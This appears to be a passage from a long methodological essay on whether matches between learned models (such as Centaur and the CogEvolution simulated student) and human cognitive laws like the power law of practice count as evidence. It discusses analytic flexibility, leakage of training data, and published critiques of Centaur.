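The best defence of the power law is the 1998 argument by Delaney, Reder and colleagues that it applies to each strategy separately, so that a person who changes method starts a new power curve. Donner and Hardy's data are consistent with this. Piecewise power functions fitted to individual curves explained 90.57% of the variance, slightly more than the 90.43% explained by piecewise exponentials with the same number of parameters.

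A gap of 0.14 percentage points is tiny, even with 25,280 curves. Donner and Hardy also used scores, not response times, and had converted them by rank to a bell-shaped distribution. This conversion can change which curve fits best, so the result doesn't tell us much about response times. The evidence for steps is much stronger than the evidence for power functions between them.

If the law holds within a strategy, the fair comparison would be between the Stroop network's learning curve and one person's practice curve for a single strategy, because a person who has settled on a strategy is much like a network that starts with sensible internal representations. The two curves would have to match in relative learning rate as well as general shape.

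Some individuals may really follow power functions because several processes are mixed within each person. The study on balance cites a proposal by Sikström that forgetting follows a power law within a person if performance depends on several memory traces that fade at different speeds. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* gives some support to this. A power function fitted four sets of forgetting data, including Ebbinghaus's own, with an average R² of 0.987. A sum of exponentials reached 0.996 and kept a small advantage after a penalty for its extra parameters. Evans and colleagues suggest that a person may similarly learn mental arithmetic on more than one timescale. In such cases the power law is true of the person, but it reflects a mixture of processes and is weak evidence of how any one of them works.

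An averaged law can also be worth explaining in its own right, because the average curve is stable and useful for predicting how a class or a workforce will improve. Explaining it would mean working out how learning rates are distributed among people, and why. Modeling that distribution would take many networks. Researchers could train them with different learning rates and starting points, fit each one's learning curve separately, and compare the spread of their rates with the spread among people. If only the averages agreed, the researchers would have matched the group without learning anything about how individuals learn.

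## Could the fit have failed?

Suppose individual people did follow the power law of practice, and a learned model reproduced their curves. The match would still tell us little if the model could have reproduced almost any curve. Roberts and Pashler raised this objection to much of psychology in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). Psychologists often gave more credence to a theory with adjustable parameters once it closely fitted some data. Roberts and Pashler called this a mistake, because a reader also needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely other results were in the first place.

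Suppose a theory predicts that the exponent of the practice curve is between 0.4 and 0.6, and an experiment gives 0.5. This result is impressive only if the measurement was precise, exponents like 0.2 or 0.9 were real possibilities, and the theorist had committed to the range. If the experiment can only locate the exponent to within 0.4 either way, the true value might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and a theory that predicted 0.8 would have survived too. If the measurement is precise but every earlier experiment also gave about 0.5, the theorist knew the answer beforehand. And if the theorist could have moved the range up to 0.8 by changing one assumption, a result of 0.8 would also have counted as a success.

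Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin, but not end, with good fits. They offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted those three as good science, but for a reason that supports their own view. Those theories clearly ruled some results out, so it was easy to see that the data might have contradicted them. Roberts and Pashler found flaws in the three psychological examples and concluded that psychology might still have no genuine one.

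The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. A bad fit is a reason to doubt a theory, so checking the fit is a sensible first step. But Roberts and Pashler are right that a good fit alone gives a theory little support, because theorists tend to keep adjusting a model until it fits.

Some comparisons between models and people are very easy to pass. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models on text versions of 13 psychology tasks. In one of them, the n-back task, a person watches a stream of items and responds when the current one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. People are prone to respond wrongly to lures, which resemble a correct match. The models also responded more to lures than to control items, so they matched the direction of the human effect, but they raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items. An effect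 can only go up, go down or stay level, so a model whose responses had nothing to do with the task would still match the human direction fairly often.

### Where a learned model gets its flexibility

Flexibility is the range of different data patterns that a model could have fitted. For an equation like the power function, it comes from a few parameters that anyone can count. A learned model offers many more opportunities, and Shah and colleagues provide a useful way of locating them. They divide a comparison between a model and people into four stages:

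1. Adapt the task so that the model can do it.
2. Choose a linking hypothesis.
3. Measure how well the model's results agree with the human ones.
4. Compare other models, or altered versions of the same model.

Their running example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of a grid of shapes. Webb and colleagues turned the shapes into digits so that a language model could read them, and found that the model often chose correctly. A researcher can repeat the first three stages, changing the wording of the task or the linking hypothesis, until a match appears. This is post-hoc fitting, which means choosing a model, its parameters or the method of comparison after seeing the human result. The fourth stage helps show which features of the model a match depends on.

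The second stage leaves the most room for choice. All four kinds of linking hypothesis that Shah and colleagues describe involve decisions that can change the result.

| Linking hypothesis | What stands for human behaviour | Decisions that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Distance between items in the model's internal representation | Which layer to use, how to represent a category, how to measure distance |
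| Surprisal | How improbable the model finds a word | Which model and layer to use, how much context to give |
| Prompting | The model's answers to the participants' instructions | Wording, format, how to treat answers outside the permitted options |
| Process trace | The text that the model writes before it answers | Which property to count, what format to ask for |

The choice of layer is a good example. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a researcher can calculate surprisal from any of them by converting that layer's internal state into word probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 21 models with between 6 and 64 layers. Earlier studies had used only the final layer and found that larger models predict human reading less well. When the internal layers were used, larger models did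 as well as smaller ones or better.

The best layer also depended on the task. In two experiments with the same stories, readers either pressed a button to see each word or chose each word from two candidates. For the button presses, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the prediction of human times by about 24 units of log-likelihood, a measure of fit, and surprisal from the last fifth improved it by about 7. For the word choices, the improvements were about 2 and 32. Kuribayashi and colleagues think early layers correspond to fast stages of reading and late layers to slower ones. This hypothesis is reasonable, and it implies which layers should do best on a new measure. But someone who only wanted a good fit could have found one for either experiment by picking the layer after seeing the results.

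Ordinary free parameters matter too. The Stroop network needed suitable starting connections, and Barman and colleagues' simulation of forgetting reached the human exponent only after they added 10,000 competing memories. Readers can at least see these numbers. Prompts and settings can have effects just as large, but they look more like details of method.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, measured those effects for "silicon samples", in which a language model answers questionnaires in place of people. In data from 85 people, scores for belief that the world is just and for gut feelings towards two racial groups had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, randomness or reasoning effort, personal details in the prompt, and ways of presenting the questions, and the resulting correlations ranged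 from −0.40 to 0.78. One combination using GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the human figure. Raising its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

The human correlation was uncertain because the sample was small. Cummins repeatedly split the people into halves and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, close to the 0.26 for the silicon samples. On average, only 45% of the combinations beat the human prediction in a given split, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the best could therefore almost always claim to have beaten the human prediction.

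Cummins then reanalysed a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 filled in missing answers to an American election survey. The strengths of the associations between GPT-3's answers correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data. Across Cummins's 53 usable variants, on a smaller set of respondents, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Survey answers are not performance laws, but researchers face the same decisions in any experiment they run by prompting.

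### When the model has read the experiment

A language model may also have learned the human result from its training text. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, looked for this in several famous experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another. The answer was obvious, but after several actors all gave the same wrong answer, people went along with them about a third of the time. Bose gave language models a text version in which five scripted participants were wrong. Some prompts described the exercise as a replication of Asch's experiment, and others described it as a routine task.

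The model gpt-oss-120B conformed on 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt included the name of the experiment, and never when the prompt left it out. In some answers it gave the correct line and then went along with the group anyway. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, with or without the name. Bose leaves open whether gpt-oss-120B was recalling Asch's results or treating the name as an instruction to conform.

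Bose also wrote new versions of the task that replaced the lines with strings of symbols, so that the model could not rely on memorised details. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 39.2% of these trials, very close to the roughly 37% that Bose uses for people. This agreement was an accident of the prompt and materials, since the same model conformed on 0%, 39.2% or 83.3% of trials depending on how Bose set up the task. Anyone who had run only the 39.2% version would have reported an excellent match.

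The power law of practice is also in textbooks, so a language model asked to simulate a learner may have been trained on descriptions of the curve it is supposed to produce.

### A simulated student

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CogEvolution*, used the power law of practice to judge a simulated school student. Researchers build such students to try out teaching methods and train teachers. Zhang and colleagues thought earlier simulated students were too static because their ability did not improve with practice.

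CogEvolution combines a language model with several other components. First, a classifier estimates how deeply the student is engaging with a problem, on four levels from passive to interactive. The program then looks for similar problems that the student has already met. If none is similar enough and engagement is high, the language model proposes several new ideas about how to solve the problem. The program picks one that explains the problem without straying too far from what the student already knows. Finally, the student's knowledge K moves towards the chosen idea h by a step of size ω, which depends on engagement:

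new K = K + ω·(h − K)

Zhang and colleagues compared CogEvolution with other simulated students, using records from 1,245 eighth-grade mathematics students. In one comparison, they tracked the error rate over 100 practice opportunities. They scored each model by its R² and wrote that a value above 0.9 "typically represents extremely high psychological validity". They also measured how often the models' wrong answers were typical student mistakes.

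| Simulated student | R² of learning curve | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.45 | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Think | 0.61 | 58.2% |
| PEERS (with a statistical model of learning) | 0.78 | 64.5% |
| CogEvolution | 0.92 | 76.8% |
| CogEvolution without the engagement classifier | 0.58 | 68.5% |
| CogEvolution without memory retrieval | 0.85 | 64.5% |
| CogEvolution without the knowledge update | 0.51 | 55.1% |

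The last three rows are the kind of comparison Shah and colleagues recommend, and they show that the engagement classifier and the update both contribute to the fit. But we already knew that a model that cannot update its knowledge will not have a learning curve. These comparisons don't show whether the full model learns as students do.

An R² of 0.9 is a weak standard for a practice curve. The traditional test is to plot the logarithm of response time against the logarithm of the number of trials, where a power function with no constant term becomes a straight line. Suppose that a learner improves exponentially, so that T = B·e^(−rN). Taking logarithms gives

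ln T = ln B − r·N

For an exponential learner, the logarithm of time falls in a straight line with N, but the test plots it against ln N. The R² is therefore the squared correlation between N and ln N, whatever the values of B and r. For trials 1 to 10, this is about 0.91, so every such learner would pass the 0.9 standard for a power law without following one. The same calculation gives 0.95 for five trials and 0.80 for a hundred, so the test is harder to pass with more practice.

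Zhang and colleagues calculated R² differently. They say they measured the fit to a power function, but their formula compares the model's error rates directly with the students'. This makes it easier for an exponential learner to pass, even over 100 opportunities. Suppose the students' error rate starts at 60% and falls exactly as a power function with an exponent of −0.5. The best-fitting exponential curve starts at 49% and levels off at 8%. Its R² on their formula is 0.93, slightly higher than CogEvolution's. The curve misses the first error rate by 11 percentage points, but this lowers R² only slightly because the students' error rates vary so much over the whole series.

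Zhang and colleagues say that the students' curve strictly follows the power law, but they did not fit an exponential for comparison. The low R² scores are also hard to interpret. Under their formula, a model that never improved would score zero at best, yet they report an R² of 0.45 for the fixed-ability models, whose curves they describe as nearly flat.

If the step size and the target stay constant, the update rule gives an exponential curve rather than a power law, because each update closes the same share of the remaining gap. With a step of 0.1, 90% of the gap remains after one update, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. To give a power law, the step would have to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. In CogEvolution the step varies with engagement and the target changes with each problem, so the curve could have another shape. Taken literally, the formula for the step gives about 1.7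 for a student who is engaging constructively, which would overshoot the target by 70% of the gap. The smooth learning curve may therefore come more from the ideas the language model proposes than from the rule. If so, the language model may have learned what a learning curve should look like.

The agreement on mistakes is better evidence, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. But the program's inputs included text from the students' own records, such as how their mistakes had been classified, so some of the agreement may have come from the inputs. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe testing the program on a separate group of students.

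### Putting the match at risk

The most direct remedy is to find out what a model can produce before comparing it with people. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, proposes doing this by comparing two distributions. The prior predictive is the spread of results that a theory implies before anyone sees the data, over all the parameter values it allows. The data prior is the spread of results that would be plausible whether or not the theory is true. A theory's predictions are risky when the prior predictive covers only a small part of the data prior.

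For CogEvolution, this would mean running the program with many step sizes and many prompts for the language model, then recording the shape of every curve. If nearly all the curves fell steeply and then flattened, the match with students would be weak evidence of a shared principle. Simulation can't fully measure a language model's flexibility, though, because the possible prompts are endless and any sample reflects what the researcher thought to try.

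Comparing rival functions is easier. Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, traces the practice to Thurstone, who in 1919 compared 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type and concluded that a hyperbola fitted best. Kadie also argues that ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight line, is inappropriate for learning data. This is another reason to distrust the log-log test. If researchers have no good reason to prefer one function, they can report results under each. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) does this for Shepard's law of generalization, reporting the entire analysis under both exponential and Gaussian curves.

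If Zhang and colleagues had fitted an exponential to their students' data, they could have said whether the power law fitted better. But a comparison can only identify the best of the functions it includes. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, asks what purpose model selection serves when we know that all the models are systematically wrong. That question applies to practice curves, since neither a power function nor an exponential describes someone who improves in sudden steps.

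A flexible model also has an unfair advantage in such a comparison, which researchers can correct for with a penalty, as Evans and colleagues did. Counting parameters is not always enough, because the power and exponential functions have the same number and one may still fit a wider range of data. The count is even less informative for a neural network, which may have thousands of connections and yet produce only one shape of learning curve under a fixed training procedure. No penalty on the final model accounts for the prompts, layers and linking hypotheses that the researchers tried and dropped.

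Preregistration deals with some of those choices by having researchers write down the model, the comparison and the standard for success before they see the results. Cummins recommends this, along with a "specification curve" that shows the results for every reasonable combination of choices. Such a record makes it harder to present a lucky combination as the only one, but the standard for success can still be too weak. Before collecting data, Bose chose a single score for replication, with a tolerance for how close the models had to come to people. Bose dropped the score after seeing the results, because any tolerance defensible for all five experiments was too loose to tell them apart. Preregistration also comes too late to stop a modeller from designing a system around a law that psychologists have known for decades.

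Researchers can guard against lucky settings by choosing them on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Cummins tried this with the two questionnaires. In half of the people, the best combination gave a correlation of 0.169, against a human value of 0.165. In the other half, it gave −0.02 against 0.357. The same procedure worked much better on the election survey, which had 500 respondents. Agreement with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. But a second sample from the same experiment tests only whether the fit was luck. A model that produces the right curve for the wrong reason would pass this test, because it would produce the same curve again.

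Predicting performance under new conditions is a harder test. In the example with an error rate that starts at 60%, the power function and the exponential are close after 100 opportunities to practise, at 6% and 8%. After 400, the power function has fallen to 3% and the exponential is still at 8%. CogEvolution could also be tested on engagement. If the targets stay roughly the same, its update rule implies that students who engage more deeply should close a larger share of the remaining gap each time, and that this share should stay constant as they practise. Zhang and colleagues have labels for engagement, so they could state the prediction for each level and check it against students whose records the program has never used.

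A correct prediction of this kind would still support CogEvolution only against rivals that predicted something else. Most theories of learning imply that engaged students learn faster, so confirming that part would do little to distinguish CogEvolution from them. Predicting a constant share is riskier because it conflicts with the power law that Zhang and colleagues used as their standard. If the students' share turned out to be constant, the result would support the update rule and count against the power law.

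## Do many matches count for more than one? Centaur and cognitive benchmarks

A flexible model can match one human result for many reasons, but a single model that matches people on memory, learning, gambling and planning may seem harder to dismiss. Allen Newell, who with Rosenbloom proposed chunking to explain the power law of practice, thought psychology needed this kind of breadth. In 1973 he complained that the field was full of isolated findings, each with its own small model, and in 1990 he called for unified theories of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms must account for many experiments. The best-known attempts are Soar and ACT-R, programs that keep the same memory and decision mechanisms from task to task.

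Many matches can count for more than one, which supports Newell's position. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 models shared a principle with people, 95% of those matched an easy law, and so did 90% of the others. One match raised the probability of a shared principle from 20% to 21%. Suppose a model is tested on 160 such laws, and its chance of matching each one doesn't depend on whether it matches the others. Every match multiplies the odds of a shared principle by 95/90, so ten matches raise the probability to 30%, and 160 raise it above 99.9%.

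Suppose instead that 95% of the models with the principle match every law, and that 90% of the models without it are flexible enough to do the same. The remaining models match nothing. The first match rules out the models that match nothing, and the next 159 add no information, so the probability that the model has the principle is 21% after one match and 21% after 160. A long list of matches is strong evidence only if a model without the principle would probably have failed somewhere on the list.

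### How Centaur works

Centaur has the largest collection of matches so far. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a data set they had compiled of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote every experiment by hand as text, so that a participant's whole session became one passage with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

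The extra training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added about 105 million new ones, or 0.15% of the original number. It adjusted the new parameters only to better predict participants' choices. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%.

The Centaur paper scores each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The paper compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with 14 specialised models, such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its average score of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's choice a probability of 64%, against 57% for the specialised models.

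They also tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the spaceship version, a player first picks one of two ships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. If one of the rare trips leads to treasure, a player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while a player who considers where the ships usually go will take the other.

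| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the 160 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the third row, Llama is a more demanding comparison than the specialised model, which did little better than guessing among three machines (a score of 1.10) because the researchers had taken its settings from a game with two machines. Centaur's improvement over Llama in every row is good evidence that training on human choices taught it something it could use in other tasks. Binz and colleagues report that it also predicted people well in six other new experiments, including moral decisions and economic games.

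### Results that go beyond the next choice

Predicting someone's next choice from a record of their earlier ones is easier than playing a whole game, so Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games itself. In the two-step task, some of its runs repeated what had worked, some planned ahead and some mixed the two, as people do. In the horizon task, which tests whether people explore an unfamiliar slot machine more when they have more turns left, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. The researchers judged these scores equivalent because they reliably differed by less than three points, a loose standard given that three points is about one standard deviation of the human scores.

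Another test used a study in which people watched players in economic games and predicted their moves. Some players were human, and the others' moves were generated by a statistical formula. In the observer's role, Centaur predicted the human players' moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial players' moves 35% of the time. The people in the original study had also struggled to predict the artificial players. Binz told the *New York Times* that Centaur must have picked up on things that are important for human cognition (Zimmer, 2025).

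The gap is more informative than an overall score, because a model that was just good at finding patterns might have done equally well with both. But Llama had already learned from a lot of writing about how people behave, and that knowledge could help a model predict the human players better without reasoning as a human observer does. Giving Llama the same test would show how much of the gap came from training on the experiments in Psych-101.

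Binz and colleagues also tested Hick's law. In its general form, the law is that people take longer to choose when the outcome is more uncertain. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, the sum of −p·ln p over the options, where p is the probability of each. A choice between two options that people split evenly has an entropy of 0.69, and one that they split 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.20, so the first should take longer. The researchers calculated entropies from Centaur's predicted probabilities and compared them with nearly four million human response times. Centaur's entropies gave an R² of 0.87, against 0.75 for Llama's and 0.77 for the specialised models'.

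Da Pelo and colleagues object that this result follows from Centaur's training. Entropy depends only on the choice probabilities, and Centaur was trained to match those to human choices as closely as possible. A model that predicted choices perfectly would therefore have the right entropies, which would track response times as well as Hick's law allows. The objection is sound. The human response times are new data, but they test Hick's law in people more than anything new about Centaur.

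The analysis is also a less direct test of Hick's law than the R² values suggest. The regression used logarithms of both quantities, so it fitted a power function instead of the law's straight line. The R² also includes variation explained by fitting groups of responses separately.

The brain-imaging results have a similar weakness. Binz and colleagues used weighted sums of Centaur's internal activity to predict the activity of each brain region in scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's. In a second data set, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's average advantage in correlation was 0.007 and was not statistically significant at any single layer.

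Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think the brain and Centaur both register what happens in the task, so the match reflects a shared problem rather than a shared algorithm. To show how easily a high correlation can arise, Da Pelo and colleagues asked ordinary language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions during the task, and the answers also correlated highly with the scans. But the instructions included an example of such a profile, so the models could have got much of the correlation by copying which regions are usually more active. The demonstration is therefore a poor comparison for Centaur, but it is a good reason to be cautious about correlations across brain regions.

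### Experiments designed to make Centaur fail

Jeffrey Bowers, who led the review of vision networks, also led a critique of Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady (2025) describes two of the team's tests in *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

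The first result is damaging because limited short-term memory is one of the best-established facts about people. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but training on them did not give Centaur a general limit of this kind. A transformer has access to everything in its prompt, so nothing in its design makes a long list hard to remember.

Psych-101 records some reaction times as numbers in the text, so the one-millisecond reaction time in the second result is a number Centaur wrote, not a measure of its own speed. Still, no person can react that fast, and a good simulation of a person wouldn't produce that number. Centaur's reaction times look human under one linking hypothesis, where researchers calculate them from entropy, and impossible under another, where researchers use the numbers it writes.

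Other critics asked whether Centaur uses the task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (*National Science Open*, 2025), Liu and Ding altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. One condition removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, another kept only the sequence of choices, and the last replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. They reasoned that if Centaur followed instructions, it should drop to about chance in the first two conditions and always answer J in the last.

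| Condition | Tasks on which Centaur beat the specialised model | Tasks on which it beat Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Order to answer J | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Choices only | 2 of 4 | not stated |

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of Liu and Ding's altered conditions, so it was using some of the information they removed. They nevertheless conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand instructions.

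That conclusion is too strong for the misleading instruction. The text still contained the choices of a real person who had followed the original instructions and often pressed other keys. To predict that person's next choice, a model should ignore an instruction the person was evidently not following. Centaur's behaviour therefore makes sense for a predictor, although it would be strange for a participant.

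The result with choices alone is harder to explain away. Xie and Zhu (2025) found much the same in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur beat the specialised models even with no task in its prompt, but on other tasks it did worse than they did when the researchers removed the history of choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can predict choices fairly well from that habit alone.

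Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this explanation on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them doing worse than chance, so choice history can't account for most of their success. A model that merely lacked information would fall only to chance, so part of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar text. The results are still compatible with Xie and Zhu's, because choice history can be enough to beat a weak specialised model without being most of what Centaur uses.

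### Predicting a person and behaving like one

An average score can be excellent even if a model fails on the few trials that matter most. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and after 50 trials the machines swap payout rates. A person picks the first machine for 54 trials, notices the change, and picks the second for the remaining 46. A simple model assumes people repeat their last choice 99% of the time. From the second trial on, it gives the person's actual choice a 99% probability on 98 trials and a 1% probability on one. Its average score is about 0.06, close to the perfect score of 0. The one trial it misses is the switch, which the experiment was designed to study. If the model plays the game itself, it changes machines about once in a hundred trials, regardless of what the machines pay.

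Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this distinction to evaluate Centaur as a stand-in for human participants. In a task with one such swap, Centaur predicted a learner's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played the game itself, it reacted less to the swap than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched from the first machine. This shows that a better prediction score can go with worse behaviour, but it doesn't show directly how far Centaur was from people, because the learner was a simulation that followed a standard learning rule.

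Training Centaur to predict the next choice may cause this problem. If it has learned that people usually repeat their choices, it can adjust its predictions when a real person eventually switches. When it predicts from its own earlier choices, it may keep repeating them.

Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played by itself it did not reproduce the way people change their choices when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had found that it played this game much as people do. Both findings can be right, because players can earn similar totals in different ways. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and an estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each point in the game.

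In a third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur had no training on this test. It predicted people less well than a specialised model did, and when it sorted the cards itself it made far more errors than people, by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

The title of their paper refers to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Chemists can use these shapes even though AlphaFold doesn't model how a protein folds inside a cell. Namazova and colleagues think a simulator of human participants could be valuable in the same way, without explaining anything, but it would have to behave like people in experiments that nobody has run yet. A theory of cognition must also describe the processes behind the behaviour. By their tests, Centaur is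 not yet such a simulator or a theory, though they call it a significant step towards predicting human behaviour.

### What the model may have read

If a model's training text contained a benchmark's answers, its scores will be too high and won't show that it can generalise. This problem is called leakage, or contamination. Psych-101 is especially vulnerable because Binz and colleagues included only experiments whose trial-by-trial data were already public. They kept 10% of participants out of Centaur's training, but they had no control over whether those participants' data were in Llama's training text. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Meta has not disclosed exactly what text Llama 3.1 was trained on.

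Descriptions of findings are probably a larger contamination risk than raw data files, since a spreadsheet of button presses looks nothing like the prose in Psych-101. An article that explains how people mix two strategies in the two-step task gives a language model the human result in words. Centaur's extra training did not include the experiments with magic carpets and three slot machines, but psychologists had published them in 2020 and 2022, before Meta released Llama 3.1. Bose's conformity tests showed that naming a famous study can be enough to change how a model answers.

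Leakage doesn't easily explain why Centaur did better than Llama, because both had read the same text before Centaur's extra training, though that training might have taught Centaur to use that text. Leakage could also explain part of the success they share. Binz and colleagues cite LogProber, a method that looks for signs that a model is familiar with the wording of a question, but it may miss a model that knows the finding in other words.

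The surest test is an experiment run after the model's training text was collected, with new materials and a result that psychologists could not have predicted from earlier work. If the model's advantage is smaller on such experiments than on older ones of similar difficulty, leakage is the likely reason.

Something similar can happen within Psych-101. Participants in the same experiment often see the same items. A model trained on most participants can learn how people usually respond to each item, then predict the other participants' responses well without learning why people respond that way.

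### What a high score validates

A high score on Psych-101 is weak evidence about a model's design. Oh and Gobet's models with between 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters matched their own reproduction of Centaur, which had 70 billion. Across the eight models they compared most closely, scores on new participants ranged from 0.509 to 0.537. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may be near a ceiling, where the remaining error comes from randomness in people's choices. Near such a ceiling, any accurate predictor gets about the same score whatever its mechanism, so the score can't be used to choose among mechanisms.

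The same models differed much more on 18 experiments left out of their training, with scores from 0.788 to 1.033. All 14 had beaten the best language model that had no extra training on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. These results are less encouraging than those in the table above, although the models were smaller than Centaur and the experiments were different.

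A model can also fit behaviour well by using information that people did not have. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five language models, none trained on Psych-101, a reference document about the two-step task. Llama 4 Maverick fit best, scoring about 0.54 against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better), and the others scored between 0.55 and 0.58. In an approximate statistical test, all but Llama 4 Maverick were significantly worse than Centaur. The researchers conclude that a good fit does not require training on human behaviour.

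Their own control experiment weakens that conclusion. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the document, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Participants learned the reward only after choosing, so the models had been using information that people lacked. The comparison also covered only 300 decisions, while the test of Centaur covered 9,702. It doesn't establish that untrained models can match Centaur on equal terms, but it supports the narrower point that a good score need not come from human-like learning.

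Da Pelo and colleagues propose a broader standard, the Minimal Cognitive Grid. It combines performance, generality (the range of abilities a system covers) and structure (how many of the relevant theory's mechanisms the system has). For the two-step task, the structural requirements include learning from each reward as it arrives, planning with an explicit model of where the ships go, and a memory that holds only a few items. Centaur scored 0.96 for performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.17 for structure. Its overall score was 0.42, with half the weight on structure.

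The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show where the model stops resembling people. The structural score also depends on the current theory of how people do the task, so a model that matched a better theory would score lower wherever the two theories differ.

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur can't lead to a unified theory because it proposes no mechanisms. A theory of cognition rules out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory, for example, allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but they think Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. They chose their title because, they argue, a poor score wouldn't have refuted anything in particular. The fault could have been in the data, the training method, the transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters, and nobody could have said which.

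The argument applies to Centaur as a theory, but it leaves out a testable claim about what Centaur can do. Binz and colleagues say that it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in ordinary language. The digit test is such an experiment, and Centaur failed it, so the claim about prediction is false in its general form.

Binz accepts part of the criticism. He told Zimmer that Centaur is not yet a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. The Nature paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

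The best argument for Centaur is a demonstration that a good predictor can help theorists. Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the strategy in the data. According to its description, people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into an equation and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the equation did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority.

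They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the first equation scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new equation 71.7. Unlike Centaur, the new equation expresses a testable hypothesis about how people decide. The researchers found it by inspecting the same choices they then used to score it, so it still needs a test on new participants. Centaur showed how much of the behaviour was predictable, which it could do without sharing any mechanism with people.

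### When breadth adds evidence

The number 160 overstates how many separate tests Centaur passed. Several of the 160 experiments use the same basic task. Oh and Gobet merge these and count 46 tasks, 38 of which have a specialised model for comparison. Orr and colleagues go further, arguing that Centaur does only one task, predicting the next token. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) extends the argument to all 12,720 pairs of experiments and concludes that, for Centaur, the two experiments in every pair are the same task with a different story.

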